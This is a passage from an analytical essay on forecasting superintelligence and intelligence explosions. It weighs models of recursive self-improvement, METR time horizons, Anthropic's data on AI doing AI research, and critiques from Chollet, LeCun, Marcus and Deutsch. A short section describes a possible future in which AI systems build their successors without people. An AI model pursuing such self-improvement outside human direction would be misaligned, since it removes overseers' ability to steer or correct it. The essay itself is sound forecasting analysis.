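2. Machines can exceed human brains at each of these abilities.
3. AI systems that can do AI research will speed up their own improvement.
4. No barrier stops the improvement near the human level.

The step from better memory, search and transfer to superintelligence relies most on the reductive account, because it requires these abilities to be sufficient for intelligence. The claim about AI research requires less, because the abilities only have to be sufficient for one field, where a computer can check many of the results. If intelligence requires something more, that would be one barrier to improvement beyond the human level, but whether improvement stops near that level also depends on physics and cost.

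Some people made forecasts from computation alone long before there was much evidence for them. Branwen recalled in his interview with Patel that Shane Legg, Hutter's co-author and later a founder of DeepMind, used to extrapolate the growth of computing power on his blog. Legg expected the first generalist system around 2019, roughly human-like agents around 2025 and AGI by 2030. Branwen was very sceptical until GPT-3 convinced him. Legg's first two dates look fairly accurate, since GPT-2 appeared in 2019 and coding agents spread in 2025, although "generalist" and "human-like" are vague enough to make those predictions easier to meet.

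More computation does buy better performance, but at a steep price. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimated the price with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a scale that combines results from many tests. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7. A tenfold increase is therefore worth

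6.5 × ln 10 ≈ 15 points,

and the next 15 points cost ten times as much again. Equal gains require ever larger multiples of compute, as they do when a chess program looks further ahead. Developers have kept up so far by increasing training compute four- to fivefold a year since 2010, but nobody can pay for that indefinitely. A forecaster who expects superintelligence soon usually needs AI to take over some of the work of improving AI.

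### Faster, more numerous or better minds

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms a superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At a million times human speed, it would do 4,000 years of full-time work in an eight-hour day. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, in the way people are smarter than other animals.

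Forecasts based on running AI faster or in more copies require no theory of intelligence, because they start with a machine that can already do what people do. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that a developer with enough computers to train a leading model can then probably use them to run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. They also warned that the first systems to match human researchers might need thousands of seconds of computation to do what an expert does in one second of thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts, at least until the software became more efficient.

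The reductive account makes a difference to forecasts about the quality of machine intelligence. If a person differs from a chimpanzee only in having more memory and better-directed search, then further improvements in both should eventually produce something as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. But if people have some further ingredient that machines lack, every copy of a machine will lack it too. For example, a million solvers who can only place dominoes on the grid will not think of colouring it, however fast they work.

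Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that digital minds can share knowledge better than brains can. Copies of a model with identical parameters can each learn from different material and then average the changes to their parameters, so that every copy gains what any of them learned. Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it. People have to explain what they know in words, and he estimates that a sentence carries only about 100 bits.

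A model with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each would exchange 128 billion bits in one round of this pooling. At 100 bits per sentence, that equals 1.28 billion sentences, which a person speaking one sentence every five seconds, day and night, would need about 200 years to say. The comparison overstates the machine's advantage, since most of those bits carry little new information and one sentence can tell an informed listener a great deal. But pooling does work, and developers already train large models by having thousands of chips process different parts of the training text and combine the results.

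Pooling gives a system more experience without reducing how much it needs. If 10,000 copies each study a different cookbook, all 10,000 cookbooks count as experience in Chollet's ratio, even though the copies shared the work. Pooling also happens only during training at present, since models in use keep nothing from their conversations. Hinton's argument is strong evidence that machines can exceed people in memory, but much weaker evidence about how well they would handle a problem that none of the copies had met.

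### What experts do, and how much better a machine could be

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala approached the question through studies of human experts such as firefighters. An experienced firefighter who arrives at an ordinary garage fire recognises the type and knows at once what to do. If the situation is unfamiliar, he imagines what would happen if he tried different actions. To lift someone out of an awkward place, for example, he might picture attaching a harness at various points on the body until he finds a way that wouldn't injure the person.

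Sotala concluded that expertise consists of a large store of patterns and the ability to use them in mental simulations. This is close to the reductive account, with patterns as memory and simulation as a search through possible futures. He then asked how far a machine could exceed people in each. In the research he cites, people's simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, apparently because working memory holds no more, while computer models handle thousands of variables. A machine could also study many games or documents at once, and could learn much about people from the enormous record of their online conversations without waiting for anyone to reply.

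A lack of clear feedback limits both people and machines. In a list of professions that Sotala reproduces, weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges become reliable experts. Stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists often don't, because they seldom find out clearly whether they were right. A machine doing their jobs would have the same trouble, for the same reason that search fails without a good test.

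The researcher Neil Lawrence objected to Bostrom's forecast on the grounds that prediction has limits, because small errors grow. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measurements ten times as precise extend the forecast by only 2 × log₂ 10 ≈ 6.6 days. Sotala accepts these limits but doubts that people are close to them. In a forecasting tournament that the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped to run, the best amateurs were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other participants were about events 100 days away.

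His best argument is that the brain's limits come from human biology. The birth canal restricts the size of a baby's head, the body can supply only so much energy, and nerve signals are slow. These limits are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits ran out exactly at the human level. This is good support for the claim that there is nothing special about the human level of intelligence.

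We can infer much less about speed from Sotala's argument. He found no way to prove a minimum time for a machine to become superhuman, and concluded that days or weeks remained plausible. The lack of a proven minimum is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that the change would be quick.

Sotala also assumes that machines will learn suitable patterns to simulate with. A firefighter's simulation is useful because the firefighter is right about how fire spreads and what a harness does to a body. The network trained on planetary orbits shows that a machine can predict accurately without such knowledge. The tournament is also weak evidence that more computation helps. Sotala thinks the best forecasters probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the rest, which suggests that they won largely by choosing the right ones.

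### Does an explosion require one thing called intelligence?

Scott Alexander argued in Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) that forecasts of superintelligence need only an ordinary, fuzzy concept of intelligence. He was replying to critics, who sometimes complain that forecasters treat intelligence as a mysterious substance that machines will accumulate. People say that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than an elderly woman because he would beat her at nearly every test of strength. The word "strong" is useful even though there may be no answer to whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger, since each might win at different tests.

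Alexander thinks "intelligent" works the same way. Scores on the verbal and mathematical parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72, almost as closely as the grip strength of a person's two hands, at 0.76. Neural networks also tend to improve at many things together as they get larger and train on more data, and he expects a big enough one to exceed people in enough ways that the gap will look like the one between people and chimpanzees.

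To show that an intelligence explosion is a coherent idea, he imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it. Whoever opens it can become stronger. Something similar has already happened with intelligence, because people clever enough to invent writing could then learn from one another's records and accomplish more. An AI system that designs better chips would be another example.

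Alexander says explicitly that this shows only that an explosion is conceivable, not that it will happen. Each box holds one dose, so an explosion requires each dose to make its owner strong enough to open the next box, even if the lids keep getting tighter.

Correlations among abilities may also weaken when developers train for one of them. Most people with a strong right arm also have a strong left one, but someone who trains only the right may not. Similarly, a developer could train a model on the tasks that speed up AI research and see little improvement on others. This would not refute Alexander's concept, since he never claimed perfect correlation, but a forecast that depended on all abilities rising together would be wrong.

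### Calculating the feedback

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that if a machine were more intelligent than any person, it could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Cunningham and colleagues point out that the explosion doesn't follow if improvements become harder to find.

Bostrom's book expresses the two forces in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance.

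Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom focused on the point after which most of the effort comes from the system itself, because effort then grows as the system becomes more capable. If recalcitrance stays constant from that point, intelligence grows exponentially.

The equation is more a definition than a theory. Any rate of progress fits it, because one can always choose a value of recalcitrance that makes it true. To forecast anything, one has to say how recalcitrance changes as the system improves.

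Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary laboratory that has a fixed set of computers and one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. The doublings then last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months. If this pattern never changed, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

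The general version is

S = I^*r*,

where S is the level of the software, I is all the research effort so far, and *r* is the number of times S doubles whenever I doubles. For S to double, I must grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the last. But after each doubling the laboratory has twice as many researchers. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

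times as long as the one before. This is 0.89 for *r* = 1.2 and 1.35 for *r* = 0.7. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance is proportional to S^((1−*r*)/*r*), so it rises as software improves if *r* is below 1 and falls if *r* is above 1.

The table's 30-day figure for the first doubling is an assumption. Eth and Davidson use about the same figure for the moment when AI takes over all the research. They estimated that a doubling took roughly six months at the time they wrote.

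| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for five doublings (32-fold) | Time for ten doublings (1,024-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 296 days | 4.4 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 219 days | 2.0 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 150 days | 300 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 121 days | 188 days |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 105 days | 144 days |
| 2.4 | 0.67 | 78 days | 89 days |

When *r* is above 1, the formula gives infinite progress in a finite time (275 days for *r* = 1.2). No real system can progress infinitely, so *r* must eventually fall as software approaches physical limits. The table shows that in the short run, the speed of the first doubling matters as much as whether *r* exceeds 1, which is what most arguments are about. Even with *r* = 0.7, software improves 32-fold in about ten months before the slowdown becomes obvious.

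### How large is *r*?

Researchers can estimate *r* from past data, using human effort in place of AI effort, by comparing how fast software has become more efficient with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, did this for image recognition. According to Eth and Davidson, its central estimate was 1.4, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th percentile of 2.4. In the table, ten doublings take two years at the low end of that range and about three months at the high end.

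Epoch's central estimates for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for planning problems), 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For language models, a preliminary analysis suggested a value at least as high as for image recognition. Eth and Davidson concluded that an explosion driven by software alone was plausible. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill agreed that it is hard to rule out, but stressed that the estimates fall on both sides of 1 and that the measures of effort and progress are very imperfect.

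Researchers also had more and more computers for their experiments during the same years, which is a problem for the estimate. If the extra computers produced part of the progress, an estimate based on the number of researchers wrongly attributes that part to people, and *r* would be lower in a laboratory whose stock of computers stayed the same. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of computers could run more of them.

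Better algorithms may also need bigger computers to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past improvements helped large training runs much more than small ones. They consider an extreme case in which an improvement raises capability only if the developer has enough training compute to exploit it. Research on a fixed stock of computers would then stall, however clever the researchers were. A less discouraging explanation they suggest for the evidence is that people looked for methods suited to large computers because they knew they would soon have them.

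Davidson and Thomas Houlden later attempted a more detailed forecast in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. A commenter objected that half the inputs to one of its estimates came from asking five lab employees to guess, and worried that readers would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. The objection doesn't refute the model, but its outputs, however precise, can't be more reliable than the guesses that go into them.

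The formula assumes that doubling software efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, and that doubling the number of researchers doubles the amount of research. These assumptions have little to do with *r*, and they hold only if the copies can do every part of the work. If research also requires something they lack, such as judgment about which problems are worth pursuing, each additional copy will add less than the one before.

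### Measuring the trend from outside

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's time horizon. If the horizon is one hour, the tasks take skilled people an hour, but the model may work on them for much less or much more time.

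Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that the horizon used to double about every seven months and has recently doubled about every four. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to a 40-hour working week in about five months, and to a working month about eight months later.

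But 16 hours is close to the longest horizon that METR's current tasks can measure, so they can't show whether the trend continued through the rest of 2026. A longer horizon on software tasks also doesn't show that a model could do a month of any other kind of work. Computers can score most of the tasks, which makes them well suited to search and reinforcement learning, and the horizon doesn't measure how much training a model needed.

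The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, combines such trends with a model of feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research. Its scenario *AI 2027*, which Alexander helped to write, came out in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and then AI research, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. In December 2025 the group published a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than its old one, mainly because it now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* put the doubling time of METR's horizons at 4 to 4.5 months, close to Anthropic's figure.

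### Measuring AI research from inside

Only the developers can see how much of their research AI does, and they have an interest in the answer. Favaro and Clark write that Claude produced more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. They acknowledge that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines without measuring their quality. In March, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Favaro and Clark think the true figure was somewhat lower.

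Some of the other results show that the models do well at search when success is easy to check. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result doesn't imply that real training runs would become 52 times faster. The comparison with people is still impressive, but the task has an ideal goal test, since the program either passes its checks and runs faster or it doesn't.

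Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open question in AI safety, whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the question and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models.

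Deciding what to do next is the hardest part of research to score. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken an unproductive turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whose choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did 64% of the time.

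These cases favour the model, because Anthropic picked moments when the person had chosen badly. In a separate set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If the two kinds of moment were equally common, a model with scores of 64% and 20% would have the better idea 42% of the time. The improvement between models is more informative than either score, and it suggests that models are getting better at steering research as well as carrying it out.

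Favaro and Clark note that most progress in AI is incremental, in answer to the objection that choosing problems matters most. Researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. New ideas as important as the transformer come years apart. So they think Claude can speed up most of the work even if it never acquires good research judgment, and they suspect that judgment may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire. Branwen guessed in 2024 that taste and long-term vision would be the last things people contributed.

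They describe three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people continue to choose its direction, or AI systems build their successors without people. They think the second is the most likely on present evidence. Clark has gone further, giving a 60% chance that some AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) notes that OpenAI also wrote about such self-improvement in December 2025 and described it as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share what they learn.

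Anthropic's staff now produce code faster than people can review it, which is one reason why faster work doesn't bring equally fast progress. If AI made 90% of a project instantaneous and left the other 10% unchanged, the project would be only ten times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham and colleagues combined figures like these into a test of whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or computers. They multiply three numbers: the return to research, which corresponds to *r*; how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable; and how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms improve. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. In the simpler formula, doubling the software always doubles research effort, so the last two numbers multiply to 1 and only *r*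 matters.

They took the return to research as about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the effort that went into them had both roughly tripled each year. Capability rises by 6.5 ECI points for each 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms, if better algorithms help as much as extra compute does. The product therefore exceeds 1 only if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than

1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15, or 15%.

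Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so switching to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

For comparison, they spread the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. That implies a gain of about 9% per point, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. The product is then a little under 0.6, so there is some feedback, but too little to sustain acceleration by itself. Reaching the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain over those 16 points.

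Even 9% is probably too high, because employees tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their work is only one input to research, which also needs computers for experiments. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from little measurable help to a great deal. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each of those points would have been worth 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect per point is rising, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

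The return to research is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI systems that write code for its staff had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than before but algorithms are not improving correspondingly faster, the return has fallen below 1. Outsiders can't check this, because the laboratories don't publish what they spend on each input.

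Cunningham and colleagues also separate the abilities that improve algorithms, which are all the feedback needs, from the broader ones that most of the economy depends on. AI could become very good at optimising programs, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, while making slow progress on everything else. They think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It might also run out quickly. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, further optimisation can at most double that use.

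A narrow acceleration would be an intelligence explosion only in AI research, and superintelligence requires far more than that. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise test scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps adjusting its parameters while people use it. Such an algorithm would supply the learning efficiency that Chollet finds missing and the lasting memory that Hendrycks and colleagues scored at zero.

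## How forecasts change if understanding or adaptability is a separate ability

Automated research might find such an algorithm in a few months, or finding it might require an idea that nobody will have for thirty years. People who think today's systems lack something important disagree about which is more likely. Someone can therefore reject the reductive account and still expect superintelligence soon, but their forecast will depend on when they expect the algorithm to be found.

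### Chollet's case against an explosion

In November 2017, two years before he published his measure of intelligence, Chollet wrote the essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. It responds to Good's argument that a machine cleverer than its designers would design one cleverer still.

Chollet argued that intelligence depends on a person's whole situation, not just their brain. People's abilities rely on their bodies, culture, tools and colleagues, so a better brain in the same surroundings soon reaches limits that thinking can't overcome. As an example, he noted that the physicist Richard Feynman reportedly had an IQ of 126, while many people with much higher scores never discover anything notable. He added that no human brain has ever designed anything more intelligent than itself, and that although civilisation might, it has been improving itself for thousands of years without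 an intelligence explosion.

Science was one of his main examples. The number of researchers grew exponentially during the twentieth century, but in his view progress stayed roughly linear, because the remaining problems got harder and larger groups were harder to coordinate.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, soon published a reply. He agreed that no mind can be good at every conceivable problem, but argued that humans, whose brains evolved on the savannah, now design spacecraft, while chimpanzees live in the same physical world and do nothing similar. Chollet could correctly answer that culture built the spacecraft, since a person raised alone would not get far, but of the two species, only humans had brains that could start accumulating such a culture.

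The evidence from science also depends on how one measures progress. Suppose a program doubles in efficiency every year, and the number of people working on it doubles too. An observer who counts each doubling as one step will call the progress linear. In the feedback model this is *r* = 1, the border of acceleration, so "linear" progress need not mean that feedback is weak. Researchers' brains also stayed the same throughout the century, whereas in an intelligence explosion the researchers would improve.

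Chollet's essay implies that AI will speed up some parts of research until the other parts limit overall progress. Several years of accelerating progress without additional staff or computers would be strong evidence against this view. Nobody has observed such a period, because AI companies keep adding both.

### Chollet's date for human-level AI

Chollet doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, but he still expects AGI. In 2024 he said that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years (Voss 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*). The abstract of his 2025 talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* states that large-scale pretraining, the first stage of a model's training, "has plateaued on true generalization". The Decoder reported that he has compared skill to travelling on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones.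 By this comparison, more pretraining would give a model more skills without making it more intelligent.

His date for AGI therefore depends on how soon machines can learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people do, which his tests are meant to measure. When ARC-AGI-3 came out and the best models scored below 1%, he said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor. He said this before the scores rose, so he could not easily dismiss the improvement afterwards.

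Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a second-hand account that summarises an article in The Decoder, reports that Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought his AGI forecast forward. It does not give the year he now predicts. If he meant progress on his own test, the time left before AGI has not necessarily halved.

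It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from better models. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level when it was run in a harness built by Nvidia. If ordinary software around an older model can do that, part of the adaptability that Chollet thought was missing may have been an engineering problem. That would be a reason to forecast an earlier date or to trust the test less.

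Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote of Astra that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and games cover very few of those skills. If Astra's successors learn new games faster than people but can't learn a new job, the games were a poor measure. If a system that still learned slowly took over most scientific work using the skills it already had, that would undermine Chollet's account as a guide to forecasting.

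### A component that someone has to invent

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks language models will not reach human-level intelligence however large they become. In his view, they lack the model of the physical world they would need to predict the results of their actions and plan ahead. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* sketches a system that would learn such a model largely by observing. The system would predict a summary of what happens next rather than every pixel.

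LeCun often supports this with a calculation. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes.

A training text of 15 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, comes to 6 × 10¹³ bytes. The child has received more data than the language model, hardly any of it text. But these figures count raw bytes, and most of what an eye sees repeats what it saw a moment earlier. Children born blind miss nearly all of this data and still learn to reason about the world.

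Marcus thinks the missing component is a symbolic world model, which uses explicit symbols and rules to represent things and how they change, much as a program uses variables and instructions.

If either of them is right, we can't predict the date of superintelligence from a trend in compute, because the date depends on an invention. Suppose the missing idea has a 5% chance of being found in any year. The chance of finding it within three years is then 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, and reaches one half after 13 to 14 years. At 20% a year, it reaches one half in about three years. Nobody has data that would distinguish these two rates, and AI systems that help with research may be raising the rate. So a missing component makes the date more uncertain, but not necessarily later.

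Hassabis is an example. In April 2026 he listed continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems that researchers still had to solve. By October he expected AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, although in December 2025 he had still thought it might be five to ten years away. He evidently expects researchers to find the missing pieces soon. (He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language was meant to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously.)

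Astra complicates the argument about invention. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds and uses symbolic world models, by which he meant the compact notes that Astra wrote about its games. He may well be right that such models were needed. But if Astra learned to write them through ordinary training, nobody had to invent a separate component, and the trends he distrusts were a better guide than he thought. As Marcus complains, OpenAI hasn't published enough about how Astra works to settle this. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects plenty of trouble on open-ended tasks in the real world.

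Some forecasts for 2027 would test these views. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, an AI researcher sceptical of very short timelines, expects AI systems within a year that can beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Folding laundry is the better test of LeCun's view, because cloth folds differently every time and text describes it poorly. If a descendant of today's language models could fold laundry that well without the kind of world model he proposes, his case would be much weaker.

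Marcus set his own public test in a 2024 bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. He listed ten tasks and predicted that AI would manage fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027. They range from learning the basics of almost any new video game within hours to making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. That objection is reasonable if the list is meant to define AGI, but the hard tasks are the useful ones for forecasting superintelligence.

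### Data and experiments as the limit

A machine that understood everything it had been told could still have to wait for more evidence. Sebastian Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) makes an argument of this kind. It starts from Bostrom's equation and asks how recalcitrance changes when a system rewrites its own software. Benthall focuses on prediction because intelligent action depends on it. A better algorithm gets more out of the available data, but only up to a limit, because the laws of probability determine how much given evidence should change a belief. Beyond that limit, better predictions require more data or more computing power, which a system can't create just by editing its code.

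Suppose a drug cures half the patients who take it. A trial with 100 patients measures the cure rate with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or 5 percentage points. Reducing the error to half a point takes 10,000 patients. A superintelligence would need that many too, unless it had another source of evidence.

But intelligence also affects how much evidence a researcher needs. To find one contaminated blood sample among 1,000, a technician who tests them one by one needs about 500 tests on average. Someone who mixes drops from half the samples, tests the mixture and keeps halving the suspect group this way needs about ten. AlphaGo Zero needed no outside data because the rules of Go are known exactly, so it could learn by playing against itself. No one knows the rules of the human body that precisely. Benthall's limit therefore restricts medicine much more than mathematics, and it restricts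 AI research mainly through the supply of computers.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, extended the argument to the whole economy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products and getting people to adopt them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades too, even if its abilities improve quickly, since hospitals and airlines can't safely learn by making thousands of mistakes.

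They also doubt that people perform far below the achievable limit on many important tasks. For example, they predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. A system that beat the best human forecasters by a wide margin would be evidence against their view. So would the safe and rapid adoption of AI in fields where mistakes can kill people.

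Slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion inside an AI company, which can give a new model to its own researchers the day it's ready. But slow adoption would limit what the resulting system could do to the rest of the world, at least while the system depended on people to act for it.

### No higher kind of understanding

The physicist David Deutsch agrees with critics of language models that understanding is essential, but he denies that machines could ever have a superior kind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that a person with enough time and memory can understand anything that any mind can, just as one general-purpose computer can run any program that another can. An artificial mind could have more speed and memory than a human one, but on this view it would not be superintelligent, because it could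 not understand anything that humans are in principle unable to understand.

Deutsch gives no date for AGI. In *Creative Blocks* (2012), he argued that it must be possible because physics allows a computer to simulate a brain, but that building it requires a breakthrough in the philosophy of how people create explanations.

The comparison with computers doesn't establish his conclusion. The man in Searle's Chinese room runs a program without understanding what it is about, whether or not the room as a whole understands. So a person who can run any program might still be unable to understand some explanations.

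Speed and equipment can also make an enormous difference. Zvi writes in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function. Other mathematicians still have to confirm the result. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. At ten seconds a line, the original would take about 24 working years to read, and the short version a little over five working weeks. Deutsch could say that a person is able to understand both, but in practice hardly anyone would read the original.

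A machine's theory would count against Deutsch's view if it made excellent predictions but the best scientists could not learn it, even after the machine had spent years teaching them. He could always answer that they needed more time, which makes his view hard to refute. His view also does little to reassure anyone who worries about superintelligence. It rules out only Bostrom's quality superintelligence, and only if "quality" means a kind of understanding that people cannot reach, so a million fast minds of human quality would still be possible.

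### Uneven abilities

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who deny that general intelligence is a single quantity, expect AI to be a "strange intelligence". It would be superhuman in some fields and worse than people in others, and even in its best fields it would sometimes make mistakes that few people would. It would then not pass the human level at any particular moment, so asking for the date would be a mistake.

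Recent models fit this description to some extent. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra has the highest overall score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 166, and a record 170 for mathematics, but scores 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. TNW lists tasks on which Astra did worse than the model it replaced, including banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. Zvi thinks its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is more intelligent but less useful in many ways.

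But these differences are small. If Cunningham and colleagues' conversion holds for the separate scores, a three-point difference corresponds to only about 1.6 times as much training compute (e^(3 ÷ 6.5)). The lack of lasting memory is a much larger gap, and an index of ordinary tests barely measures it.

Uneven progress matters most for forecasts of superintelligence, because the definition covers virtually all domains. Suppose there are ten important abilities, and each has a 90% chance of being far above the human level by a given year. If they always improve together, the chance that all ten reach that level by then is 90%. If they improve independently, the chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, though the chance that at least one does is almost 100%. A forecaster can therefore expect powerful and dangerous systems well before any system meets the definition.

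Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn against judging a system's general ability from one result, whether a silly mistake or a brilliant IQ score. Tracking the full range of abilities over several generations of models would test their forecast better. If the weakest abilities keep catching up with the strongest, AI is becoming less strange, and forecasting a single date for superintelligence starts to make sense again.

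| Account | Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, search and transfer are sufficient at scale | Superintelligence follows from more compute and data, possibly soon | Systems with far more of all three still stall on unfamiliar problems |
| Intelligence depends on its surroundings | Bottlenecks prevent an explosion | Progress accelerates for years without extra staff or computers |
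| Intelligence is learning efficiency | AGI comes when machines learn new tasks as efficiently as people | Slow learners take over most scientific work anyway |
| Language models lack a component | The date depends on an invention | Their descendants reach human level without anyone designing the component |
| Data and experiments set the pace | Change takes decades, even with very capable AI | Machines make large gains in medicine or forecasting without new data |
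| People can already understand anything | Machines become faster and better equipped, with no higher understanding | Scientists cannot learn a successful machine-made theory, however long they study |
| Abilities are many and uneven | There is no single threshold to date | Weak abilities catch up with strong ones as models improve |

### When performance is enough

The usual reply to all these views is that a system's power and danger depend on what it does, a point Chalmers made about his own forecast. This reply works against Searle and Feser, whose arguments allow the machine to perform perfectly, but not against LeCun, Marcus or Chollet, who expect the performance itself to fall short until someone supplies what is missing.

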